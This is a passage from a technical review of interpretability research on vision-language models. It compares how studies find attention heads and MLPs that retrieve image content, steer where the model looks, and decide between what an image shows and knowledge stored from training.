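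The choice of query tokens can reverse the ranking of two heads. Suppose one head gives the banana 60% of its attention at the word "banana", 4% at each of the other five tokens of the question, and 2% at the last position of the prompt. Its score is 0.13 when averaged over the question's tokens and 0.02 when measured only at the last position. Another head gives the banana 1% at every token of the question and 30% at the last position, so its scores are 0.01 and 0.30, respectively. Both heads attend to the banana, but from different positions in the prompt.

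### Heads that look in the right place

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, used attention heads to locate objects without extra training. They kept the heads that send a large share of their attention to the image, and among these preferred heads whose attention has low spatial entropy, meaning that it forms a compact patch. A few of these, called localization heads, consistently attended to the object that a phrase named. The attention maps of three such heads were good enough to produce a box or an outline around the object. The study did not test whether the model itself relies on these heads.

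In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads whose attention moves when the subject changes. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. They scored each head by the attention from the last prompt token to the panel being asked about, averaged over the six questions and 500 strips. The top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads were mostly in layers 20 to 28. When the model described a strip freely, these heads attended to each panel as the description reached it.

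Gandikota and Bau asked the model about the whole strip and steered its answer by adding a large number to the heads' attention scores for one panel and subtracting it from the scores for the other five. Another AI model judged which panel each answer matched. The answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 trials, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. Steering 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%, and steering all the heads produced unusable answers. Steering the top 100 heads by the localization-head criterion, only 26 of which were in their own set, gave 60.2%.

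Steering also worked on ordinary photographs. When Gandikota and Bau steered the heads towards an object's box, the model named that object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% when they steered other heads. They could also change the target every 50 tokens while the model was writing. The model kept numbering its panels "1, 2, 3" but described whichever panel the heads were attending to.

The size of the contrast depends on which heads serve as the control, though. When Gandikota and Bau drew the 100 control heads from those with gaze scores below the median, steering the controls redirected 38.6% of answers instead of 14.6%. The gap was small in some other models, such as LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where steering the top heads redirected 35% of answers and steering the controls redirected 27%. In Qwen2-VL, Ovis1.5 and InternVL3.5, steering the top heads redirected 63 to 69%. Gandikota and Bau hypothesize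 that heads of this kind develop only when developers train the image encoder together with the language model.

### Heads that the model needs for pointing

Park and colleagues gave models a phrase and asked for the coordinates of a box around the object it describes. They scored each head by the attention it sent from the output tokens, which spell out the box, to the image tokens inside the true box. They then set the outputs of the 20 top-scoring "visual retrieval heads" to zero, which is 1.7 to 2.6% of all heads in the four models they studied most closely.

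Across eleven models, this cut accuracy on RefCOCO, a set of photographs with such phrases, by 56 to 85 percentage points. (The abstract gives "up to 80", but InternVL3-8B went from 93.6% to 8.8%.) The models still wrote well-formed coordinates, but the boxes were in the wrong place. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered accuracy by at most 8 points. In the four main models, zeroing the heads found on RefCOCO also lowered accuracy by 9 to 41 points on seven benchmarks, which include questions about attributes, counts, spatial relations and mathematical diagrams. Zeroing random heads lowered it by less than 5.

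Searching with 5 to 10 labelled examples recovered nearly the same 20 heads as searching with 200. The heads also transfer between models that share a language backbone. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B both build on Llama 3 but differ in image encoder and training. When Park and colleagues zeroed the heads in each model that had the same layer and head numbers as those found in the other, Magma's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 0% and LLaVA-NeXT's from 85.8% to 5.8%. Model pairs that share Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 also lost far more accuracy this way than when random heads were zeroed. So the language model's earlier training on text seems to largely determine which heads fetch information from the image.

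Zeroing 20 heads in this version of LLaVA-NeXT nearly eliminated its ability to point, although Golovanevsky and colleagues concluded from their NOTICE experiments that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not perform image grounding. Gandikota and Bau could barely steer a related LLaVA-NeXT model, but a model that is hard to steer may still depend on a few heads.

However, zeroing a head also removes any information it carries from the text. The collapse in accuracy therefore shows that the models need these heads for pointing, but it doesn't show that they need them for information from the image.

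### Ranking heads by their effect

Other studies rank heads by the effect of changing their activations instead of by attention score. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this for counting in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They generated pairs of pictures with different numbers of black dots, such as three and five, but otherwise the same layout. Patching whole layers showed that the image tokens carried the count up to about layer 15 of 28. After that, their influence dropped and the last position of the prompt became more influential, peaking at layer 23. Patching the question's tokens had almost no effect.

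Che and colleagues then patched each head's output and measured the change in the answer's logit difference. They counted a head as important if the change was above 0.05, which selected 43 of the 784 heads. To interpret these heads, they converted each one's output into words with a variant of the logit lens. Two groups stood out:

- Cross-modal routing heads, mainly in layers 18 to 24, attend strongly to the image, and their outputs translate into number words.
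- Counting aggregation heads sit in later layers and pay little attention to the image, yet their outputs also translate into numbers. They seem to collect a count that earlier layers have already extracted.

A search based on attention to the image would find the routing heads but miss the aggregation heads, even though they matter for the answer. Che and colleagues' example of a routing head, head 23 of layer 19, is also among the 20 visual retrieval heads that Park and colleagues list for the same model, assuming both papers use the same numbering for layers and heads. One match is weak evidence, but it would be odd if counting dots and drawing boxes used entirely different heads to attend to objects.

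Che and colleagues also describe "visual grounding heads" in layer 1, which attend to objects and whose outputs translate into colour and shape words. They describe a late head that outputs "1" whenever any object is present. These labels rest mainly on attention maps and translated outputs. The evidence for the routing and aggregation heads is stronger because patching showed that they affect the count.

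In November, Gandikota returned to the gaze heads with a different search in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The team showed Qwen3-VL-8B a row of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ended with "Answer:", so the model had to produce the letter next. They designed pairs of runs in which patching a location, a request or a finished answer would each lead to a different letter, so they could tell from the letter what a patch had carried.

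They traced the following steps:

1. At the word "star", 16 "binding heads" in layers 15 to 21 match the requested shape against the image and produce a pointer to the right panel. Patching their outputs made the model answer from the other run's panel in 85.9% of cases.
2. A further 16 "relay heads", mostly in layers 19 to 23, copy this pointer from "star" to the colon. Blocking their attention to the text left only 7.8% of answers unchanged, compared with 99.8% for random heads from the same layers.
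3. At the colon, 32 gaze heads follow the pointer back to the panel and read the letter.

This is closer to a circuit than a list of high-scoring heads, because it shows how the groups connect. For example, Gandikota and colleagues found that the pointer acts through the gaze heads. When they patched the binding heads but held the gaze heads' queries (the vectors that determine where a head attends) at their original values, the model kept its original answer in 98.4% of cases.

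Searching by effect also found a better set of gaze heads than searching by attention. Patching the queries of the 32 heads found by effect redirected 74.0% of answers, while patching all 100 of the earlier Gaze Heads redirected 64.2%. Giving the 32 heads the other picture's content at the same location changed the letter to match in 93.7% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the earlier heads. Of the 32 heads, 23 were also in the original top 100. Part of the remaining difference comes from the task, since a search on panels of drawings instead of letters found partly different heads.

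The gaze heads seem to fetch something closer to a concept than to a word. In a version with coloured shapes, Gandikota and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from a run with a different picture and a question in a different language. The model then named the other picture's shape in 82.0% of cases, always in the language of its own question.

### Twelve versions of one score

Gandikota and Bau validated their heads by steering, and Park and colleagues validated theirs by masking. They also used different questions, query tokens and images to find them. Kadir and Sonntag crossed these choices in one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to see which of them matter:

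- The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or a description ("Find the truck.").
- The query tokens were the last prompt token, the tokens of the question, or the output tokens.
- The images were strips of comic panels or strips of photographs.

This 2 × 3 × 2 design gives twelve scores, each used to pick the top 100 heads. Two random halves of the same data gave sets that shared 96 to 99 heads. Changing only the images kept a median of 84 heads, changing the question kept 55, and changing the query tokens kept 49. Which heads researchers identify as visual thus depends heavily on how they question the model and at which positions they measure attention. In an extreme case, the setting closest to Gandikota and Bau's and the one closest to Park and colleagues' question-token variant shared only 2 of their top 20 heads.

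Kadir and Sonntag then ran the same two tests on all twelve sets. The steering test used a grid of four photographs. Its score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right photograph, minus the probability when they attend to a wrong one. The masking test used a multiple-choice question about a single photograph. Its score is how much the right answer's probability falls when the heads can't read the image, with a correction based on an unrelated photograph. Each cell below gives the result for heads found on comics, then for heads found on photographs:

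| Question | Query tokens | Steering score | Steering score, mean of 20 random sets | Masking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| position | last prompt token | −0.003, 0.159 | −0.039, 0.092 | −0.009, −0.002 |
| position | output | 0.033, 0.073 | −0.079, 0.025 | 0.017, 0.038 |
| position | question | 0.139, 0.169 | 0.061, −0.056 | 0.043, 0.036 |
| description | last prompt token | −0.303, −0.132 | 0.303, 0.257 | 0.002, −0.002 |
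| description | output | 0.078, 0.102 | 0.173, 0.084 | 0.030, 0.010 |
| description | question | 0.173, 0.148 | −0.086, 0.147 | 0.116, 0.126 |

None of the twelve sets steered the model significantly better than its matched random heads ($p$ values ranged from 0.14 to 1). The sets that combine a description with the last prompt token pushed the model away from the right answer. The random sets varied widely in score, and neither their layers nor how much they normally attend to the image explained this variation.

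Masking gave much clearer results. Random sets averaged within 0.004 of zero, so even small effects stood out. All four sets based on the question's tokens beat all 20 of their random sets, while no set based on the last prompt token did. Kadir and Sonntag tested the two sets that combine a description with the question's tokens against 250 random sets, and both remained significant after correction for twelve comparisons ($p = 0.048$). The other ten sets could not have passed this correction with only 20 draws, so their failure is not evidence against them.

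The necessary heads differ from the others in attending to the region the question is about while the model processes the question's words. Heavy attention to the image doesn't explain the effect, since the 100 heads that attend to the image most had a masking score of −0.002, no better than chance.

Calling these heads "necessary" needs some qualification. With the best set blocked from the image, the probability of the right answer fell only from 0.995 to 0.883, so the other heads were nearly always enough. Kadir and Sonntag got larger effects when they used a grid of four photographs and hid one cell from the heads. Hiding the target's cell instead of another cell reduced the probability of the right answer by 0.18 to 0.38 for all eight sets based on question or output tokens, but by at most 0.007 for the four based on the last token. The largest possible reduction was about 0.72. The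 model evidently depends more on a particular set of heads when it has to read the right photograph from among several.

### Why random heads can steer

Even random heads can redirect an answer, probably in part because the intervention is so strong. Adding $\beta$ to an attention score multiplies that token's weight by $e^{\beta}$ before softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. Gandikota and Bau used a $\beta$ of 10,000, and Kadir and Sonntag kept this value. At that strength, any head attends only to the chosen region, so a head that normally attends to text starts copying image content into the residual stream.

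A weaker push affects heads more selectively. If a hypothetical head gives 60% of its attention to the text, 10% to the target region and 30% to the rest of the image, $\beta = 3$ raises the target's share to 77%. If another head gives 98% to the text, 0.5% to the target and 1.5% to the rest of the image, the same push raises the target's share only to 9%. With $\beta = 10{,}000$, the target's share reaches 100% in both heads.

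A small pilot by Kadir and Sonntag also supports this. At $\beta = 3$, the two most necessary sets had steering scores of 0.87 and 0.79, far above the averages of their random sets (−0.10 and 0.20). The set closest to the comic-strip Gaze Heads also scored higher than its random sets (0.31 against −0.13). However, the pilot used only five random sets for each comparison, so the smallest possible $p$ was 0.17.

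The November experiments by Gandikota and colleagues support this reading. Instead of adding a huge number, they gave each head a query from a real run. This milder intervention redirected 74.0% of answers when applied to the gaze heads and 0.0% when applied to 32 random heads from the same layers. The gaze heads therefore appear to be special, although the original steering test was a poor way to show it. Kadir and Sonntag's result casts more doubt on strong steering than on the heads that researchers found with it.

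### Question tokens or output tokens?

Park and colleagues found that output tokens work best as query tokens, but the strongest sets of heads in Kadir and Sonntag's masking tests came from the question's tokens. The table shows accuracy on RefCOCO after Park and colleagues zeroed the top 20 or 50 heads from each version of their score. Lower accuracy means the model depended more on those heads.

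| Model | No heads zeroed | 20 heads, output tokens | 20 heads, question tokens | 50 heads, output tokens | 50 heads, question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 20.4% | 51.1% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 8.8% | 15.8% | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 32.0% | 45.7% | 17.0% | 10.4% |

With 20 heads, the output tokens do better, by a wide margin in Qwen3-VL-8B. With 50, the question's tokens do better in two of the four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. So the two versions seem to find many of the same heads but rank them differently. Kadir and Sonntag's results support this, since their question-token and output-token sets share 70 to 79 of 100 heads when the question is a description.

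The test tasks probably account for much of what remains. To draw a box, a model writes several coordinates one after another, and its heads can attend to the object again each time. In Kadir and Sonntag's tests, the answer is a single letter, which the model predicts at the last position of the prompt, so the tests can't detect a head that matters only while the model is writing. Blocking the image only at the question and the answer options gave a masking score of 0.140, as large as blocking it everywhere. Blocking it only at the last position had no effect.

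The two papers also masked heads differently, so their effect sizes are hard to compare. Park and colleagues removed each head's whole output, while Kadir and Sonntag only stopped the heads from reading the image. Blocking 20 heads from the image lowered the probability of the right answer by no more than 0.04, whereas zeroing the output of 20 heads in the same model cut pointing accuracy by 71 points. Some of that gap must come from the tasks, because choosing one of four names is far easier than drawing an accurate box. The rest may come from information that these heads read from text. Running both kinds of masking on both tasks would separate the two explanations.

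Redundancy helps explain why heads found from the last prompt token can redirect an answer that doesn't depend on them. In the task with letters inside shapes, Gandikota and colleagues stopped the 32 gaze heads from reading the image, and the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases. Tokens between the name of the shape and the colon had also read the letter. When the researchers blocked both routes, only 2.6% of answers were right. When they instead let only the shape's name and the gaze heads read the image, 95.1% were right. The gaze heads can supply the answer, but the model has a backup, much like the one that Salazar and colleagues found.

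The amount of backup may vary between models. Kadir and Sonntag repeated the masking test on five more models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ovis and InternVL families, comparing each set of heads with one random set. Blocking the heads selected using question or output tokens always did more damage than blocking the random set. The last-token heads mattered little in four of the models, but in Qwen3.5-9B their masking score was 0.22, about as high as the other sets.

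## Which parts decide between the image and stored knowledge?

Even when an attention head retrieves "blue" from the image, the model can still answer "yellow" because other parts of it supply the colour learned in training. To find the parts that decide between the two, researchers give a model counterfactual images and compare cases where it answers from the image with cases where it answers from stored knowledge. They have mostly used two collections, one of recoloured and resized objects and one of odd scenes.

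### Blue strawberries and a wolf howling at the sun

To build the first collection, Visual CounterFact, Golovanevsky and colleagues listed objects with a well-known colour and found a photograph of each on a white background. For each object, they chose a false colour from the common colours that LLaVA-NeXT rated least likely, then changed the object's hue while keeping its texture and shading. Another 877 pictures invert familiar sizes, for example by showing a fly bigger than a strawberry. Shown one of these, Qwen2-VL named the larger object in the picture 94% of the time, but correctly named the one that is usually larger only 23% of the time.

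They also found a way to switch a model between the two answers. They gave it the same altered picture with the "this" question and the "most" question. At each layer $l$, they recorded the last token's hidden state $h^l$ at the MLP and averaged the difference over $D$ pictures:

$$S^l = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h^{l}_{i,\text{this}} - h^{l}_{i,\text{most}}\right)$$

Adding this steering vector to the last token over a range of layers moved an average of 92.5% of colour predictions and 74.6% of size predictions from the usual answer to the one in the image. The vector controls the outcome, but it doesn't identify which heads or MLPs normally do. Since only the question differs between the two runs, adding the vector may amount to little more than changing "most" to "this" in the question.

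Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, tested models without telling them whether to use the image or stored knowledge. Their WHOOPS-AHA! collection pairs 500 pictures of odd scenes with unfinished sentences. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and its sentence is "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" became the most likely word at 26%. Across the 436 pictures that passed their checks for LLaVA-NeXT, the model still rated the usual word as more likely than the word matching the picture 27% of the time. For Gemma 3 12B, the figure was 24%.

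To see where the two words come from, Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of every attention block, MLP and head at the last position. Attention blocks tended to favour the picture's word and MLPs the usual word, most strongly in the upper layers. They then picked the 20 heads that most consistently favoured each word. The heads that favoured the picture's word directed 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for those that favoured the usual word.

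They tested both groups at once by multiplying the first group's attention to the image by $1-\lambda$ and the second group's attention to the text by $1+\lambda$. A positive $\lambda$ raised the share of usual answers to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma 3, while a negative one lowered LLaVA-NeXT's share to 16%. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect. These heads can therefore influence the decision, but changing both groups together doesn't show which group matters more. The search also misses heads that affect the choice indirectly, by changing the input to later heads, because the logit lens only finds heads whose output directly promotes an answer word.

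Ortu and colleagues also argue that the heads that promote the image's answer work only when image and stored knowledge conflict. When they suppressed these heads' attention to the image on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about ordinary photographs, accuracy didn't change. But yes/no accuracy is a coarse measure, and other heads may have compensated. Vankadaru and DuTell selected heads in the same way but measured logits instead. On images that conflicted with stored knowledge, ablating the heads lowered the image answer's lead by 1.30 logits in LLaVA-NeXT and 1.86 in BakLLaVA, a related model. On images that agreed with it, the lead fell by 0.66 and 1.53. So the heads also contribute when there is no conflict, though only about half as much in LLaVA-NeXT.

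### One picture, two questions

Lietzow and colleagues used patching, which can also find heads that never write an answer word. They studied Qwen2.5-VL at 3 and 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-NeXT at 7 billion, and PaliGemma 2 at 3 and 10 billion. The models were right at least 86% of the time when asked what colour a recoloured object was "here". When asked what colour it "usually" is, with the same picture, they were right only 18 to 56% of the time, because they often gave the colour in the picture. Each picture the researchers selected had both a grounded answer and a prior-driven one.

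The search had three stages, all at the last position of the prompt:

1. They patched the residual stream between the two runs, layer by layer. At least 80% of the effect built up within a window of 7 to 16 layers, which began 52 to 76% of the way through the network. Copying from the "here" run into the "usually" run flipped half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than copying the other way.
2. They patched every head in both directions, so each head had two restoration scores. They placed the heads along the line on which these scores varied most and selected those more than two standard deviations from the centre. "Promoting" heads move the answer towards the source run in both directions, and "suppressing" heads push against it. Together they make up 2.5 to 4.8% of all heads.
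3. They zero-ablated all the promoting heads as a group.

The small percentage in the second stage isn't good evidence that few heads matter, because the threshold largely determines it. On a bell curve, about 4.6% of heads would lie more than two standard deviations from the centre, whatever they did. The ablation in the third stage is much stronger evidence. The table gives its results, followed by those for heads from the image contrast, which varies the picture instead of the question:

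| Model | Promoting heads, prompt contrast | Prior-driven answers flipped | Grounded answers flipped | Image contrast: prior-driven flipped | Image contrast: grounded flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
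| PaliGemma 2 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

Without the heads from the prompt contrast, the models mostly gave the colour in the picture even when asked for the usual colour. Lietzow and colleagues call this pattern "vision-default, prior-override", meaning that the image determines the answer unless a few heads bring in stored knowledge.

Those heads duplicate each other more in some models than in others. In the smaller PaliGemma, removing head 7 of layer 15 alone flipped 58.7% of prior-driven answers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing any single head flipped at most 9.4%, and 85.5% of the answers that flipped when the whole group was removed stayed the same no matter which single head was removed.

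#### Routing heads and writing heads

To work out what the selected heads do, Lietzow and colleagues took the difference between each head's outputs in the two runs and translated it into words with the logit lens. In every model, a few late heads placed the picture's colour among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples. These writing heads add the answer directly to the residual stream. Most of the other selected heads almost never did so, but removing them as a group changed the answer. Lietzow and colleagues call them routing heads because they seem to control which information reaches the later layers.

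As expected, the selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT attend more to the image with the "here" question than with the "usually" question. The image's share of their attention is 0.19 to 0.24 higher. In PaliGemma, the share hardly changes, so the heads must extract different information from much the same places.

"Routing" is a plausible label for these heads, but it is partly inferred by elimination, because they affect the answer without writing it. Path patching from the routing heads to the writing heads could test the label. Without that test, there is evidence for two groups of influential heads, but not for a circuit connecting them.

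#### Why the MLP effects look weak

Only the two Qwen models had promoting MLPs. Removing them flipped 74.0% of prior-driven answers in the 3B model and 28.8% in the 7B model, but at most 1.4% of grounded ones. In the other three models, removing the suppressing MLPs flipped 11 to 24% of prior-driven answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly amplify stored knowledge once the heads have selected it.

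I would be cautious about the "mainly". If an MLP at the word "banana" retrieved "yellow" whichever question followed, its output would be the same in both runs, so patching it would do nothing. The experiment also patched only the last position, so it didn't test MLPs at earlier words. The weak effects fit Ortu and colleagues' finding that upper MLPs favour the usual word, but they don't show how much MLPs contribute to retrieving the fact.

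#### Odd scenes instead of colours

Lietzow and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 42 odd scenes from the WHOOPS! pictures, the source of WHOOPS-AHA!, with answers that were mostly not colours. For a snowplough clearing sand, for instance, one question asks what it clears here and the other what it generally clears. They kept the scenes for which the model's two answers differed, which left very few:

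| Model | Scenes | Earlier promoting heads found again | Prior-driven answers flipped | Grounded answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 26 | 8 of 9 | 15 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33 | 19 of 21 | 16 | 2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21 | 20 of 24 | 8 | 3 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 17 | 7 of 8 | 10 | 2 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 27 | 12 of 12 | 16 | 1 |

The difference between the last two columns is statistically significant in every model except LLaVA-NeXT ($p = 0.227$). Finding nearly the same heads again is good evidence that they aren't specific to colour. The flip counts are less certain because the samples are tiny and the same scenes were used to select the heads and to test them.

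The replication also does not distinguish heads that weigh the image against stored knowledge from heads that help decide the answer only by passing on what the question asks for. Like the original experiment, it compares two questions about one picture, so both experiments would identify a head that only detects whether the question asks about "here" or about the general case.

### Is the image really the default?

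The image contrast offers a partial check on that ambiguity. It flips 1.8 to 40.6% of grounded answers, while the prompt contrast flips 68 to 96% of prior-driven answers, and Lietzow and colleagues conclude that grounded answers are more robust. The comparison is fair because each figure comes from the heads that do the most damage to that kind of answer. But the gap varies widely. In the larger PaliGemma, 88.7% of prior-driven answers flip compared with 1.8% of grounded ones, while in Qwen2.5-VL 3B and LLaVA-NeXT the ratio is only about two to one. In those two models, a small set of heads supports many of the grounded answers too.

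Part of the gap may also arise because it is measured by counting flipped answers. In an invented example, the logit difference between "blue" and "yellow" is +5 with the "here" question and −1 with the "usually" question. If the promoting heads contribute 2 logits to whichever answer the model gives, removing them changes the differences to +3 and +1. Only the prior-driven answer flips, although the heads contributed equally to both. This situation is likely because the models often answered "blue" even when asked what is usual, so "yellow" may have had only a small lead on many of the pictures that remained. Reporting the change in logits for both questions would show how much of the asymmetry is not due to counting flips.

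A control with matched random heads would help for the same reason. The study's closest comparison is removing the suppressing heads, which flipped 0.5 to 19.2% of prior-driven answers. But each model had only 2 to 14 suppressing heads, always fewer than its promoting heads.

The position of the intervention also matters. If a head's output is removed at the last position, the head can still carry visual information to the question's tokens, where other heads can pick it up. Results from Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that grounded answers are much easier to disrupt at the image tokens. On WHOOPS-AHA!, ablating the 20 heads that most strongly wrote the image's answer at the last position reversed 10 to 15% of grounded answers in three LLaVA models. Removing 256 dimensions from the vectors at the image tokens reversed 34 to 42% of grounded answers and only 3 to 5% of prior-driven ones. Removing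 random sets of 256 dimensions had almost no effect.

Ablating the heads also changed answers in models that work quite differently from LLaVA. The test covered eight architectures, including one with cross-attention and one with no image encoder. In seven of them, the ablation reversed 4 to 25% of grounded answers, while ablating random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. In the eighth, Gemma 3, it reversed only 1.8%. The heads therefore contribute to grounded answers, but these answers usually survive without them, as Lietzow and colleagues would predict.

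"Default" also suggests a fixed preference, whereas the balance shifts with the picture and the prior. Vankadaru and DuTell fitted this formula to their models' choices:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{image wins})}{P(\text{prior wins})} = a\log\tau - b\,\pi + c$$

Here $\tau$ measures how clear the image is, and $\pi$ is the prior's lead when the model receives no image. Both weights were clearly positive in ten of eleven models. So a clear image and a weak prior each make the model more likely to follow the image, and neither effect seems to depend on the other. But together they explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between choices, so most of what decides a particular case remains unknown.

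### How knowledge can overrule the image in one study and not in the other

Lietzow and colleagues describe models in which the image tends to override stored knowledge. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* describes models that encode the colour of a blue banana in the image but still answer "yellow". Both studies used the recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact and included LLaVA-NeXT among their models.

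Both accounts can be true because they explain different answers. In Lietzow and colleagues' experiment, "yellow" is the correct reply to a question about what is usual, whereas in the other study it is an error in reporting the picture. Lietzow and colleagues excluded every picture for which the model said "yellow" when asked about "here", and those are the failures that the other study tries to explain. For LLaVA-NeXT, 80 of 467 pictures remained. Most of the others dropped out because the model instead said "blue" when asked what is usual.

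The patching results look contradictory too. In *Arbitration Failure*, replacing the last position's state flipped at most 1% of answers, while in Lietzow and colleagues' work it flipped half of them by layer 12 in LLaVA-NeXT. The difference lies in what each patch has to carry:

- In *Arbitration Failure*, the patch has to carry "yellow" into a run on a blue banana, where later layers can still read blue from the image tokens.
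- In Lietzow and colleagues' experiment, both runs use the blue banana. A patch from the "here" run only has to bring the request to report the picture, because the later layers can find the blue themselves.

This explanation fits the order Lietzow and colleagues observed. A request to report the picture could take effect early, because the image tokens still supply the colour. A request for the usual colour may have to pass through more layers before the answer is fixed. If so, the lag reflects when each request takes effect, as well as any difference between vision and knowledge.

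The studies also look at different depths. *Arbitration Failure* chose its patching layers from the crossover, which comes 36 to 71% of the way through the network. Lietzow and colleagues' window starts at 52 to 76% and can extend to the final layer. An early patch at the image tokens tests whether the colour is available, and a late patch at the last position tests which colour the model is about to give.

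Vankadaru and DuTell did study failures. Their sentences don't tell the model to rely on knowledge, but it still sometimes gives the usual word instead of the image's answer. They traced where the evidence for the image's answer is held by patching in activations from a greyscale copy of each picture. In all eleven models, this evidence moved from the image tokens to the last position 53 to 74% of the way through the network. The depth of the move differed between failures and successes by no more than 2% of the network's length in nine of the eleven models compared. The estimates are too imprecise to prove that the depths are equal, but they suggest that the image's evidence takes the same route even when the model doesn't give the image's answer.

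Strengthening that evidence corrected only some of the failures. Tripling how far the 20 heads' outputs deviated from their average reversed 12 to 33% of prior-driven answers in nine models. On another set of pictures, this worked better than changing random heads in only five of the nine models, and it also made grounded answers wrong. A next step would be to ablate Lietzow and colleagues' promoting heads on pictures of blue bananas that a model wrongly calls yellow. If the answers changed to "blue", the same heads would account for both the correct use of knowledge and the errors.

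### Can training or a single vector control the choice?

*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models can switch between the image and stored knowledge on request. Its WhatIfVis benchmark has 3,049 examples about colour, size, count, weight and an object's surroundings or typical features. Each example comes with two instructions, "Consider only the image" and "Ignore the image". A model gets credit only if it prefers the image's answer under the first and the usual answer under the second. A model that disregarded the instructions would score 0%, and one that guessed separately under each instruction would score 25%.

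They first checked whether the image's content survives inside the backbone. They trained a decoder on ordinary photographs to redraw a picture from its final-layer image tokens, then gave it tokens from pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. Human annotators found that wrong number of legs in 93 to 98% of the redrawn pictures, although the same three models almost never answered correctly about these animals. This extends the evidence from colours to counts. The result shows that the count survives in the final-layer image tokens, but not that the last position could have used it, because no later layer reads those tokens.

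Li and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The untuned models followed both instructions on so few examples that there was little to patch, so they fine-tuned each model on 1,136 examples about surroundings and typical features. They then patched the attention outputs at the last position between runs with the two instructions, and searched for a continuous band of layers where this flipped the answer. Every model had such a band in the middle-to-upper part of the network. The widest covers 12 layers, from 10 to 21 in Qwen3.5-4B, although they describe the bands as narrow. Both runs use the same image, so a band may again be where the model acts on the instruction. Fine-tuning may also have changed where that happens.

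At the end of each band, they trained a unit vector $u$ that separates the two instructions. To steer an untuned model, they removed whatever the last position's state $h$ had along $u$ and put in a constant $c$, with one value for the image and another for knowledge:

$$\tilde{h} = (I - uu^{\top})h + c\,u$$

The prompt then needed no instruction. The table gives averages over the six models:

| Condition | Right under both settings | Follows the image when it should | Ignores the image when it should |
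|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with instructions | 14.7% | 45.7% | 68.9% |
| Fine-tuned, with instructions | 52.7% | 62.5% | 88.4% |
| Untuned, learned vector, no instruction | 37.7% | 54.7% | 77.6% |
| Untuned, random vector, no instruction | 5.9% | not reported | not reported |

One direction recovers more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and it works in models that never had that fine-tuning. Li and colleagues take the random vector's low score as a sign that an arbitrary direction disrupts the model. The low score could equally mean that the random vector does nothing, because with no instruction in the prompt, the answer would then be the same under both settings and the score would be close to 0.

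Control remained poor on some attributes. Fine-tuning brought colour close to 80%, although none of the training examples came from the colour set. Counts improved but stayed below the other attributes, and weight barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest this is because relative weight isn't directly visible, so the model has to infer it from a tilted balance, despite a strong prior about which object is heavier.

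The untuned models' reliance on the image also varied by attribute. They relied more on the image for colour and size, but more on the prior for counts, weight and surroundings, even when told to consider only the image. Lietzow and colleagues found the heads behind "vision-default" mainly with colour, one of the two attributes for which the models favoured the image. For counting the legs of an altered animal, the prior would more accurately be called the default.

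## Which parts make a model repeat a false premise or report an absent object?

A model's stored knowledge that bananas are yellow can conflict with the image, but the prompt can also mislead the model. It may assert something false, as in a request to describe "the red banana", or ask whether there is a fork beside the banana when there isn't one. Although the question doesn't assert that there is a fork, models sometimes answer "yes", especially if the object is common in such scenes.

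### When a caption contradicts the image

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLMs and found that they trusted text disproportionately when it disagreed with the image, which the paper calls "blind faith in text". *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) reached a more mixed result by asking four 7-billion-parameter models either what a picture showed or what its false caption said. For example, a picture of a dog might be captioned "A photo of a cat". InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked for the caption, so they were biased towards the image.

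Qwen2.5-VL's preference for the image over the caption depended on the pictures. It named the picture's subject correctly 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, but only 34.5% on CIFAR-10, whose pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels. The model may follow a clear caption when the image is unclear. The preference also varied between models. On the synthetic scenes of *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%.

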